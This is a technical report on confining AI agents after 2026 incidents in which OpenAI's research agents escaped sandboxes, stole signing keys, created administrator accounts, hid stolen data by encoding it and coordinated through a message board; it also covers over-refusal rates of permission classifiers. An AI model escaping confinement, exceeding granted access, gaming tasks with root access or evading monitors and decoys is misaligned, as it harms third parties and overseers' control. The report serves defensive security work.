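| Regular automated attacks on the boundary by OpenAI's own models | In development | August |
| Stored copy of the web for all frontier reinforcement learning | In use | October |
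| Automatic stop when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet | In use | November |

In August, other research workloads could still fetch live pages through the cached service with case-by-case approval from OpenAI. A significant number of workloads were still paused because they did not yet meet the new requirements.

The new network failed on September 20. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), an agent in a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the DNS filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the structured argument that the training run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable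 models.

No report suggests that this agent used a found credential, but it could presumably have sent a leaked token through the same gap to the service that accepts it. The failure also raises doubts about the two layers, because either this training run did not yet have both or both let the same traffic through. In August, OpenAI described a design in which a single failure should stay contained, but less than a month later a single gap let traffic through.

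Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). On October 23, OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its strongest models had found new paths to the internet when it used them to attack the new boundaries. According to 虎嗅网, the offline environment still needed some connections for metrics, logs and identity checks. In one test, an agent got the metrics service to visit outside addresses on its behalf. OpenAI says it has fixed this.

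The metrics service was an indirect egress path, like the package service in July. OpenAI's testers found it before an agent used it in a real run, which is an improvement. But testers will have to keep looking for such paths, because engineers keep adding services and each one may have its own outside connection.

By November, OpenAI was also relying more openly on detection. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, because isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Research workloads must also stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). At the average pace of July 11, the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, agents would take about three actions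 in that time, enough to use a stolen token and copy the result elsewhere. A fast stop can therefore shorten an intrusion but can't replace a closed network.

### Anthropic's changes

In April, before any of the incidents it later reported had come to light, Anthropic started a company-wide security effort. As part of it, the company blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, retired shared internal services, and required the remaining services to verify each other's identity. These identity checks make it harder for an agent to use one service to reach another, but they do not help when the first service has permission to make the request.

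These measures did not cover the networks of outside testing companies, where the misconfiguration was. Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same isolation rules. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

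Anthropic also searched recent records of its internal tests and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None of these compromised systems outside the sandbox, but Anthropic was still fixing them at the end of August.

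## Virtual machines and hardware-held keys

Network rules and credential brokers depend on the agent staying inside its sandbox. An agent that takes over the host machine can read whatever that machine holds, such as its cloud credentials, the broker's stored keys or other agents' tokens. Isolating the sandbox from the host protects those secrets, but not the ones inside the sandbox. McKerchar notes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that an agent with secrets and internet access can leak them from any sandbox.

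### What must fail before the host's keys are exposed

Suppose the harness on the developer's laptop runs the shop's tests in a container. A container gives programs their own view of files and processes, but they still share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A single suitable flaw in that kernel can let the agent reach the developer's SSH key. Ghosh points out that the same flaw affects every container on the machine.

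Operators can make a container stricter by filtering its system calls. gVisor goes further by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. This second kernel handles most system calls itself, so an agent usually has to compromise it before attacking the host. But *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor below virtual machines because the host still handles some system calls.

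A microVM runs its own kernel, so an agent that breaks this kernel controls only the microVM. To break out of the microVM, the agent also has to break the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that provides the virtual hardware. Firecracker, one such monitor, emulates only a few devices, which leaves less to attack. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, reports that Firecracker is used by Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services and by the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox.

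*SideKernel* treats microVMs as stronger than containers but leaves open how they compare with Seatbelt, the Mac's built-in sandbox. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but enforces a policy on what a program may do, so which is stronger depends on the attacker.

If the credentials are kept on a separate physical machine, the agent shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with them. To reach them, it would have to attack that machine over the network or find a credential that works there.

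| Isolation | What must fail before host credentials are exposed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The shared kernel | Setup work that can be out of proportion to a very short command |
| gVisor | Usually gVisor's own kernel, then the host's | 2 to 5 ms per new connection; file reads about 20% to 40% slower |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine monitor or the host's support for it | Start-up in the low hundreds of milliseconds; memory for another kernel |
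| Separate machine | A service on the other machine, or a credential for it | A whole computer |

The table applies only if nobody has given the agent another way to reach the credentials. If the developer shares her home directory with the microVM so that the agent can find the shop's code, the agent can read her SSH key without breaking out of the microVM. A virtual machine in the cloud may also be able to contact the metadata service, from which agents obtained node credentials at Hugging Face.

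Start-up time matters more when the harness starts new sandboxes often. *Sandlock* (2026), which confines agents' code with ordinary Linux features, gives the example of a 50-millisecond Python command and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. If each such command had to wait 200 milliseconds for a new microVM, it would take five times as long. A harness that starts one microVM for a session of several hours incurs this delay only once.

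The gVisor figures come from *Caging the Agents*, whose healthcare agents wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model reply, so an extra 5 milliseconds per connection hardly matters. The overhead may matter more for a coding agent, which reads many files, and *Sandlock* warns that some build tools run slowly or not at all under gVisor. Memory is mainly a problem for operators who run many agents on one machine, because each microVM loads its own kernel.

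### OpenAI's move to microVMs

On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents gained root access on the virtual machine that hosted their containers. On July 19, agents used a Linux flaw to get from one of the package service's containers to the machine that hosted it.

On July 20, OpenAI required all workloads in this research environment to run in microVMs. Its August plan is worded more narrowly and requires virtual machines for "high-risk or untrusted model code".

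Both July breakouts started in a container, and OpenAI does not describe an agent breaking through a virtual machine monitor in either. This is good evidence against relying on a shared kernel but weak evidence that microVMs will contain agents. In AISI's July test no agent left its virtual machine, but none tried to. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) states that agents have already escaped from virtual machines as well as containers, through misconfigurations and software bugs.

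A designer should assume that the agent will get root access inside its sandbox. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website had no setting for. The agent discovered that its browser ran with root privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It was rewarded, which may have taught the model to do the same again. In a microVM, the agent could still have cheated, but the machine it took over would have held nobody else's secrets.

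MicroVMs would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because an agent in any sandbox with access to the package service could have used that service to reach the internet. Running the agents' own code in microVMs would not have blocked the July 19 takeover either, because the takeover began in the package service's container. The services that agents can contact need at least as much isolation as the agents do.

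### Keys that software cannot copy

Some hardware can use a key without revealing it. A hardware security module is a separate device built for this, mostly found in data centers. Many ordinary computers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that does a similar job, and Apple's devices have the Secure Enclave. A program sends the hardware a message and gets back a signature. An agent that searches every file on the computer will not find the key, because it isn't in a file.

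Holding keys in hardware protects only keys that sign or decrypt data. A service that accepts a password or an API key has to receive the secret itself, so some program must hold it in readable form before sending it. Hardware can therefore protect the key behind a holder-bound token, but not an ordinary bearer token.

If the signing key of OpenAI's package service had been in a hardware module, agents could not have copied it on July 13, and the agents on July 19 would have had no key to reuse.

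But the package service had to be able to get tokens signed, so agents running code inside it could have had the module sign an administrator's token with a distant expiry date, and left that token behind instead. The agents on July 19 would then have found one working token, which OpenAI could have canceled, rather than the means to make as many as they liked.

Ordinary signing hardware cannot interpret the data it signs, so an operator could put a small service in front of it that, for example, blocks requests to sign any administrator's token without a person's approval. The agents would then have had to break into that service too.

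### The Agent Authenticator proposal

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes hardware-held keys designed for agents and modeled on passkeys. A passkey replaces a password with a separate key for each website. The device keeps the key in secure hardware, and the browser decides which website the key is for, so a fake website can't trick the user into logging in. Agents can't use passkeys by themselves because a person has to confirm each use, for example with a fingerprint.

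In Ganesan's design, a program called the authenticator runs separately from the agent and controls the keys. The developer's agent could publish `shop-ui` as follows:

1. The authenticator creates a key for the package registry in secure hardware. It also produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of how the hardware protects the key.
2. The developer reads a plain-language description of what the agent may do and signs it with her own passkey. This signed statement, the mandate, lists the services, the actions, an expiry date and the actions that need her approval each time.
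3. When the agent asks to publish, the harness takes the registry's address from the live connection. The model cannot choose the address that goes into the signature.
4. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. It then sends a summary to the developer's phone, and her approval covers only this one action.
5. The registry checks the signatures, the mandate and a counter that must rise with every use. It then issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

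The counter helps to detect a copied key, because two holders of the same key will sooner or later present numbers out of order.

The threat model has four kinds of attacker. The first plants instructions in text that the agent reads. The second runs malicious code on the same computer with the same user's rights. The third operates hostile servers, and the fourth controls the software image of a cloud sandbox but not the hardware beneath it. Ganesan argues that planted text can at most make the agent request actions, and that code on the same computer cannot copy the keys.

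Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator or kernel privileges on a developer's machine, physical attacks on the hardware, a compromised login provider, and a person who knowingly approves something harmful. The first exclusion is serious, as it is for CapSeal. An agent with root access to the laptop could not copy the key, but it could impersonate a program that is allowed to use it.

An agent may not even need root access. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for programs it launched, but it checks this in software. The developer's approval on her phone is a stronger barrier because the agent does not control the phone.

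The design also depends on the harness supplying the right address. An agent that can alter the harness may be able to get a signature for any service the mandate permits.

A service can require a minimum level of protection for the agent's key:

| Level | Where the key is |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In software |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation; also covers agents with only a cloud identity |
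| AL2 | In dedicated hardware such as a TPM, while the rest of the computer is not isolated |
| AL3 | In a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code |

A registry could require AL2 and human approval for publishing, for example, and accept less for reading.

Nobody has built the full system yet, but Ganesan estimates from incident reports that it would have blocked three of five earlier credential incidents and contained the other two. The estimate is most convincing for the 2025 attack on Nx, a set of tools for programmers. Malicious packages in that attack collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and keys held in hardware would not have been on those machines' disks.

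Adoption may be the harder problem. Ganesan cites a survey of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. If a service accepts only these, the authenticator would have to get an ordinary token and keep it away from the model, much as existing brokers do.

### A separate confidential machine for the broker

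The *Airlock* prototype assumes that the agent has full control of its machine's kernel, a possibility Ganesan excludes. It uses confidential computing, in which the processor and its firmware prevent even the host's operating system from reading or changing a virtual machine's memory.

Airlock has two such virtual machines. One runs the agent and its tools, and the other holds the credentials, the policies and the software that enforces them. The agent's machine has only two ways out, a network connection and a file system, and the second machine operates both. As with other brokers, the agent gets placeholders instead of the real credentials, so even if it found another route to the internet, it wouldn't have the user's keys.

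Abdollahi and colleagues also assume that the host may be malicious and help the agent. A conventional sandbox fails completely in that case, because the host enforces the boundary. In Airlock, trusted firmware enforces it, and neither the agent nor the host can change the rules once they are in place.

The second machine also logs the agent's connections and file operations and copies the log to an outside service that never deletes entries. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the service has stored a record of it. An agent that later took over the second machine could use the credentials and write false entries, but could not change the records already stored.

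No commercial processor yet has the Arm features that Airlock uses, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured it on an inexpensive development board that imitates them. Airlock slowed file access and short network messages by less than 15%. It reduced network throughput by 51% to 70%, compared with running the agent and the enforcement software in the same virtual machine. The lower throughput would rarely affect an agent that mostly exchanges text with its model, but it would noticeably slow one that downloads large datasets.

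Airlock's guarantees don't cover physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, or misuse of services that the agent is allowed to contact. A service could also repeat a credential in its reply. Attestation shows which software the machine started with, but not whether an attacker has compromised it since. The second machine runs its own Linux kernel and processes every request the agent sends, so a flaw in how it reads those requests could expose the keys.

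### Proofs that cover every input

Any of these barriers can fail because of an undiscovered flaw. Formal verification tries to rule out such flaws with a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program always behaves as its specification requires.

Formal verification used to be extremely expensive. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its proof took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, and few companies would have considered doing that much work for a credential broker that changes every month.

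AI has greatly reduced the labor of formal verification. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof, so it does not matter if a model sometimes writes nonsense. Less than a year later, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

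The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the program under test exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof, including roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

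The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries, and do not rule out bugs in other parts of the libraries. They hold when each program runs a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

The same approach is spreading to x86, the processor family in most servers and many laptops. On October 30, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof of how a complete Linux program behaves on x86.

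A broker that never crashes could still add the GitHub token to a request for the wrong host. To rule this out, somebody would have to specify which requests may receive which token, and then prove that the broker follows this rule. Claude has proved this more demanding kind of property for the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format, showing that it conforms to the published standard. That standard already existed, but each company would have to write its own rules for credentials.

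In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing the specification is now the bottleneck. They describe how Claude Opus 5.5 translated the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into a formal language and produced 16 sets of bug fixes. They think this succeeded at finding bugs but did not establish whether the code is correct.

Flaws can also survive outside the part of a system that has been proved correct. The compression program lean-zip has proofs for compressing and decompressing data. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes one bug in its archive reader, which had no proofs, and another in the underlying software, which every proof had assumed to be correct. For a sandbox, the equivalent assumptions include the correctness of the processor, the firmware and the administrator's settings.

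Proofs could have helped against some of the flaws in July, such as those in the package service and in Hugging Face's dataset processing, if the specifications had covered them. They would not have helped with the shared connector credential, because the clusters that accepted it were working as configured.

Proof is most practical for small programs that stand between an agent and many credentials, such as virtual machine monitors, brokers and signing services.

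## Revoking credentials and testing the limits

If isolation, brokers or network rules fail, the operator may have to assume that an agent has copied a credential. A bearer token works from any copy, so deleting one copy leaves the others usable. The operator has to make the credential itself stop working, along with everything the agent obtained by using it.

Suppose the package-publishing token on the developer's laptop turns up in an agent's output. Her company would need to:

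1. Stop the agent, so that it cannot collect the replacement keys too.
2. Find every copy of the token. Programs that rely on it will need a new one, and a stolen copy may be stored beside other stolen secrets.
3. Revoke the token at the registry, which disables every copy at once.
4. Revoke whatever the agent made with the token, such as new tokens or accounts.
5. Replace any signing key the agent could have read.
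6. Rebuild every machine whose software the agent could have changed.
7. Let agents run again.

In an emergency, the company should revoke the token before it finishes looking for copies, even if that breaks some legitimate programs for a while.

### OpenAI's alerts and revocations

OpenAI responded to its agents three times in the summer of 2026. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's August report.

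| Date | OpenAI's response | What the agents did around then |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Investigated an alert about a network scan and let the test continue | Had created two administrator accounts the evening before |
| July 5 | Took the package service offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Had run commands on the service since June 29 |
| July 6–7 | Brought a rebuilt service online, then resumed cyber tests | Reached the internet at 00:06 on July 8 |
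| July 13 | None | Stole the service's signing key |
| July 19, 12:03 | Received an alert about unusual identity requests | Read 956 secrets and took over a host machine in the next four hours |
| July 19, 17:37 | Began stopping the tests | Had created another administrator account at 16:48 |
| July 20 | Removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding the cluster | |

Stopping the test on June 27 would have left the two administrator accounts in place. But the agents first ran their own commands on the service two days later, and stopping the test might have led someone to find the accounts a week earlier.

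The July 5 response was much more thorough. OpenAI kept the compromised service's storage as evidence and built a replacement, so responders did not have to find and undo every change the agents had made. The staff who handled the June alert had seen agents using the service as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of this when they approved the repairs.

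Rebuilding a server also does not change what a model has learned. The agents that set up the new message board on July 8 ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the unintended internet access were available. Revoking their credentials removed their access but did not change their tendency to look for more.

On July 19, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. If an operator revokes credentials while the agents are still running, the agents may steal the replacements.

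OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved, but it found and shut down another version on July 29. Operators therefore need a list of running agents as well as a list of keys.

### Why the leftover signing key still worked

The agents that regained administrator access on July 19 used key material that earlier agents had left in a cache. The earlier agents had apparently stolen the key on July 13, so nobody could have revoked it on July 5. It stayed valid for six days because OpenAI had not noticed the theft.

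Revoking tokens does not help while the key that signs them is still valid. Suppose a service accepts any token with a valid signature unless the token is on a list of revoked ones. An agent has the signing key and has forged one administrator's token. The operator's options have different effects:

| Operator's action | Legitimate tokens | The forged token | A new forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the forged token | Work | Refused | Works |
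| Add a new signing key but still accept the old one | Work | Works | Works |
| Add a new signing key and reject the old one | Refused until reissued | Refused | Refused |

Only the last option locks the agent out, and it also logs out every legitimate program at once. Delinea calls replacing a signing key "a global, coordinated, breaking event" and says teams put it off for this reason. In routine maintenance, a service can avoid the disruption by accepting both the old and new keys for a while, but after a theft this would let the thief keep using the old key.

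Replacing the key every day would have made the leftover copy useless by July 19, but it might not have kept the agents out. Earlier agents had stolen the key through a flaw that OpenAI did not block until July 20, and agents that found the flaw again could have stolen the new key the same way.

### Finding the copies

Hugging Face first ran a simple search of its logs for stolen secrets. According to noze, this search missed three quarters of them because the agents had split their data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. Investigators found the missing secrets after they reproduced the agents' key and decoded the data.

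Even the longer list may have been incomplete. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face as saying that it could decipher "most of the agent payloads". An operator should therefore treat the secrets it finds in the agents' files as a minimum and replace every secret the agents could have read. Hugging Face did much the same when it also rotated credentials beyond those it knew the agents had taken.

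Hugging Face reported that commercial AI models refused to help with the decoding because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator studying attack commands from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

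Outsiders had copies of the stolen files too. The security company HiddenLayer had noticed two public repositories where the agents stored material during the intrusion, and its systems automatically retrieved 510 of the 544 objects listed there. Some were stolen files with their contents largely intact. Criminals could have collected them the same way, and deleting the repositories afterwards would not have removed copies already made.

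Only the issuer can revoke a credential, so an operator whose agents steal other companies' keys has to contact those companies. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20 and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own intrusion, which helped OpenAI realize that its agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

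Detecting a leaked key often doesn't lead to its being revoked, data from GitGuardian suggests. Of the secrets from 2022 that the company had detected, 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells secret scanning and benefits from a high figure, but testing whether a key still works leaves little room for interpretation. The secrets it detected may not be typical of all leaked keys.

### Alerts that did not stop the agents

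Accounts differ on why Hugging Face's monitoring did not lead to a faster response. Delinea writes that the software linked the signals but failed to alert the on-call staff, whereas noze writes that the signals were never combined during the attack. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that linking the signals revealed the compromise, which favors Delinea's account.

On June 27, the alert reached people at OpenAI, and they decided to let the test continue. Faster paging would not have changed that decision, so OpenAI has also changed how staff should respond to alerts. Teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In August, OpenAI was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

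OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI knew what to look for when it ran that comparison. The warning would also have helped little under the June practice of letting such tests continue.

### Checks before a harness goes into use

A credential inventory lists every secret that the agent's programs can read. Delinea argues that if a flaw lets an intruder read any file on a machine, it exposes at least the credentials stored there, and that few companies have counted those credentials. The inventory for the developer's laptop has four entries: the SSH key, the cloud key, the publishing token and the database password.

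A useful inventory also covers what each credential can be used to obtain. At Hugging Face, the right to request new tokens from the cluster was as valuable as a stored key, and Delinea notes that companies rarely list such rights. noze suggests asking which accounts have unlimited administrator rights and why, and whether signing keys are stored among secrets that a compromised program could read. noze also counts it as a finding if nobody can answer these questions without checking.

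Companies can't do this by hand for long. GitGuardian estimates that there are 109 machine accounts for every human employee. Scanning software helps, but it can miss a password that looks like ordinary text. It can also miss a lot when somebody has disguised the secrets, as Hugging Face's first search showed.

Connection tests check the network from the agent's position by running a program that tries to get out of the sandbox. The incidents of 2026 suggest several routes to try.

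| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Where this route was open |
|---|---|
| Load a public website | The test environment in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company |
| Get traffic out through name lookups | OpenAI's search task in September |
| Have a permitted service fetch an outside address | OpenAI's package service |
| Request credentials from the metadata service | Hugging Face's workers |
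| Leave a file that another run can read | OpenAI's package service |
| Connect out from another machine in the exercise | The test of Anthropic's research model |

Each test should include a connection that is supposed to work, such as one to the model's API. Otherwise, a broken test program that cannot connect to anything would make the sandbox look sealed.

A decoy credential is a fake key that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The developer could put a fake cloud key in her home folder and have the cloud provider report any login with it. The key should grant no access, so that an agent can do nothing with it except trigger the report. OpenAI's plan for its research environment includes "deception-based tripwires", which presumably include such decoys, but the company gives no details or results.

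Decoy credentials would probably have worked against the July agents, which often checked whether the credentials they found were valid. They checked the 14 Hugging Face tokens, a pair of cloud storage keys and several tokens for Hugging Face's messaging platform. A decoy among Hugging Face's 136 production keys would have had a fair chance of attracting a login attempt.

An agent may try a real key before a decoy, and the connector credential gave the agents administrator rights on two clusters within a second. An agent can also avoid a decoy it recognizes. If the sandbox has no route to the cloud provider, a login attempt with the decoy would not reach the provider, so the operator would have to look for the decoy in blocked traffic or in the agent's commands, where simple encoding could hide it.

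The alerting system must also be out of the agent's reach, unlike OpenAI's security monitoring tool, whose credentials agents read on July 19.

These checks need repeating because networks change. OpenAI writes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, none of which looks relevant to security at the time. The company is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work. In August, its existing security teams were carrying out the initial assessments while it developed the attacks it plans to run with its own models.

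### What a passed test shows

On July 6, OpenAI's rebuilt package service was refusing requests for outside addresses, so a connection test that day might well have passed. Less than two days later, agents got out through the service. A passed test shows only that specific attempts failed against the configuration in place at the time, and it cannot rule out routes that nobody tried.

Tests with real agents can find escape routes that the designers did not think of, but a small number of runs can easily miss rare failures. Suppose an agent runs 300 times and never escapes. If its true escape rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the operator can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But Anthropic's first search found incidents in only about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have only a 1.3% chance of revealing the problem.

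This calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use. OpenAI's agents were not independent, because one agent's discovery on the message board could help hundreds of others. They were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked, so a test with only short tasks would have underestimated the risk. A more demanding test would give agents plenty of time and include some tasks they cannot solve within the boundary.

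A model's behavior also depends on its harness and system prompt (standing instructions). In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when it used the harness and system prompt from its commercial products. A model could therefore pass a test in its commercial setup and still be dangerous in a research run with only a generic prompt.

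Testing what credentials permit gives more reliable results than testing how an agent behaves. An operator can try every credential in the inventory on every service the agent can contact and record what access it gives. The results don't depend on the agent's prompt, its persistence or how its behavior varies between runs, and they hold until someone changes a setting or finds a flaw. Testing Hugging Face's connector credential on two clusters before July would have shown that it had administrator rights on both.

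## What strict confinement costs

Removing a credential or closing a network route may also remove something that a task needs. The developer's agent cannot fix a test that depends on a database it is not allowed to contact, or install a library from a registry that the network blocks.

Delay is the smallest drawback of strict confinement. CapSeal's broker added a fraction of a millisecond to each request, and a microVM takes a few hundred milliseconds to start, which hardly matters to an agent that works for an hour. Failed tasks, wrongly refused actions, approval requests and the work of maintaining rules are much bigger problems, and they give people a reason to loosen the confinement.

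### Wrongly refused permissions and actions

Some designs prevent an agent from completing certain tasks even when they work as intended. CaMeL, for example, completes fewer tasks than an agent without its restrictions. Other designs block tasks because their restrictions are based on a wrong estimate of what the agent needs.

In Noyan's test of task-based permissions, the trained classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model given only six examples, did so in 11. If the operator enforces these decisions, the agent either fails the task or has to ask a person for the missing permission.

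Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a necessary permission, and at least 90% of grants, averaged across permission types, had to be correct. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Making a model more or less cautious mostly traded one kind of error for the other. In the table, excess risk is the average number of risk points from permissions the task did not need.

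| Model and setting | Excess risk per task | Tasks that lost a necessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, strictest | 0.42 | 27% |
| Trained classifier, recommended | 0.53 | 21% |
| Trained classifier, loosest | 0.97 | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, standard | 1.12 | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 10% |

The trained classifier's wrong refusals were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15 permissions, so Noyan found no simple rule that would fix them. Because the test had only 100 tasks, the classifier's true error rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 30%.

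Fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions also blocked legitimate tasks. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, these rules blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in the three departments they affected. Some jobs require an agent both to read a database and to send something out.

A filter that checks each action separately can make fewer mistakes, because its decision depends on what the agent is about to do. Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. Even at that rate, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls in one session has a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal, if the errors are independent.

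Anthropic therefore lets the agent continue after a refusal. The harness returns the reason, with an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. It escalates to a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, so a typical mistake requires only one retry.

The classifier wrongly refused few calls, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Its quick first stage missed only 6.6% of these actions, but used alone it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls.

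### Approval prompts and the 93% figure

Many harnesses ask the user whether to allow doubtful actions. Critics of this approach, such as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), often cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's article on auto mode, which gives no sample size, period or breakdown by request type. A later Anthropic article attributes it to usage data from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% and doesn't explain the change.

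A high approval rate does not show how many harmful requests users approved. Suppose users review 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and approve 930. Careful users might refuse all ten harmful requests and 60 harmless ones. Users who refused 70 requests at random would approve about nine of the harmful ones. The approval rate is 93% in both cases, so an operator also needs to know which requests were harmful.

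Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline would fit approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so some of the decline may reflect differences between testers.

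The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier beats manual review. Even so, a boundary that relies on a person to notice one bad command among dozens looks weak.

Data from real use also supports this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

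Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, a plan gives them something to judge, and a harness could use it to ask once for all the access a task needs.

### Fewer prompts inside a firm boundary

Confinement can make an agent easier to use, because a harness doesn't need to ask about actions that the sandbox makes harmless. Anthropic added sandboxing to Claude Code partly for this reason (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write to its workspace without asking, but has no network access by default. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

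A developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would then see 16. If attention declines with the number of prompts, she should also review each of the 16 more carefully. But the drop in prompts does not show that her keys are safe. Under the sandbox's default settings, a shell command that reads her SSH key may run without the approval it once needed, so the network block has to stop the key from being sent out.

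A firm boundary is even more useful for people who cannot judge the requests. Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom cannot tell whether a shell command is dangerous. Anthropic therefore put the agent in a virtual machine with access to a folder the user chooses.

At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop out and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some needed to contact databases on the user's computer. Customers' security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and administrators now get event logs afterwards instead of live monitoring.

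### Exceptions to the boundary

Coding agents install packages, browse documentation and use accounts at several services. In its article on auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation.

Before the July incident, OpenAI made two exceptions of this kind, WebCache and the package service, for workloads that needed web pages or software packages. It writes that its earlier network rules "balanced security and utility" based on how it understood the threat at the time. The compromise was reasonable for agents that used both as intended, but some agents used them to get out.

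Individual users make exceptions too. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had one allowing an interpreter such as Python. The two rules are nearly equivalent, because an agent that can run any Python program can do almost anything the user can.

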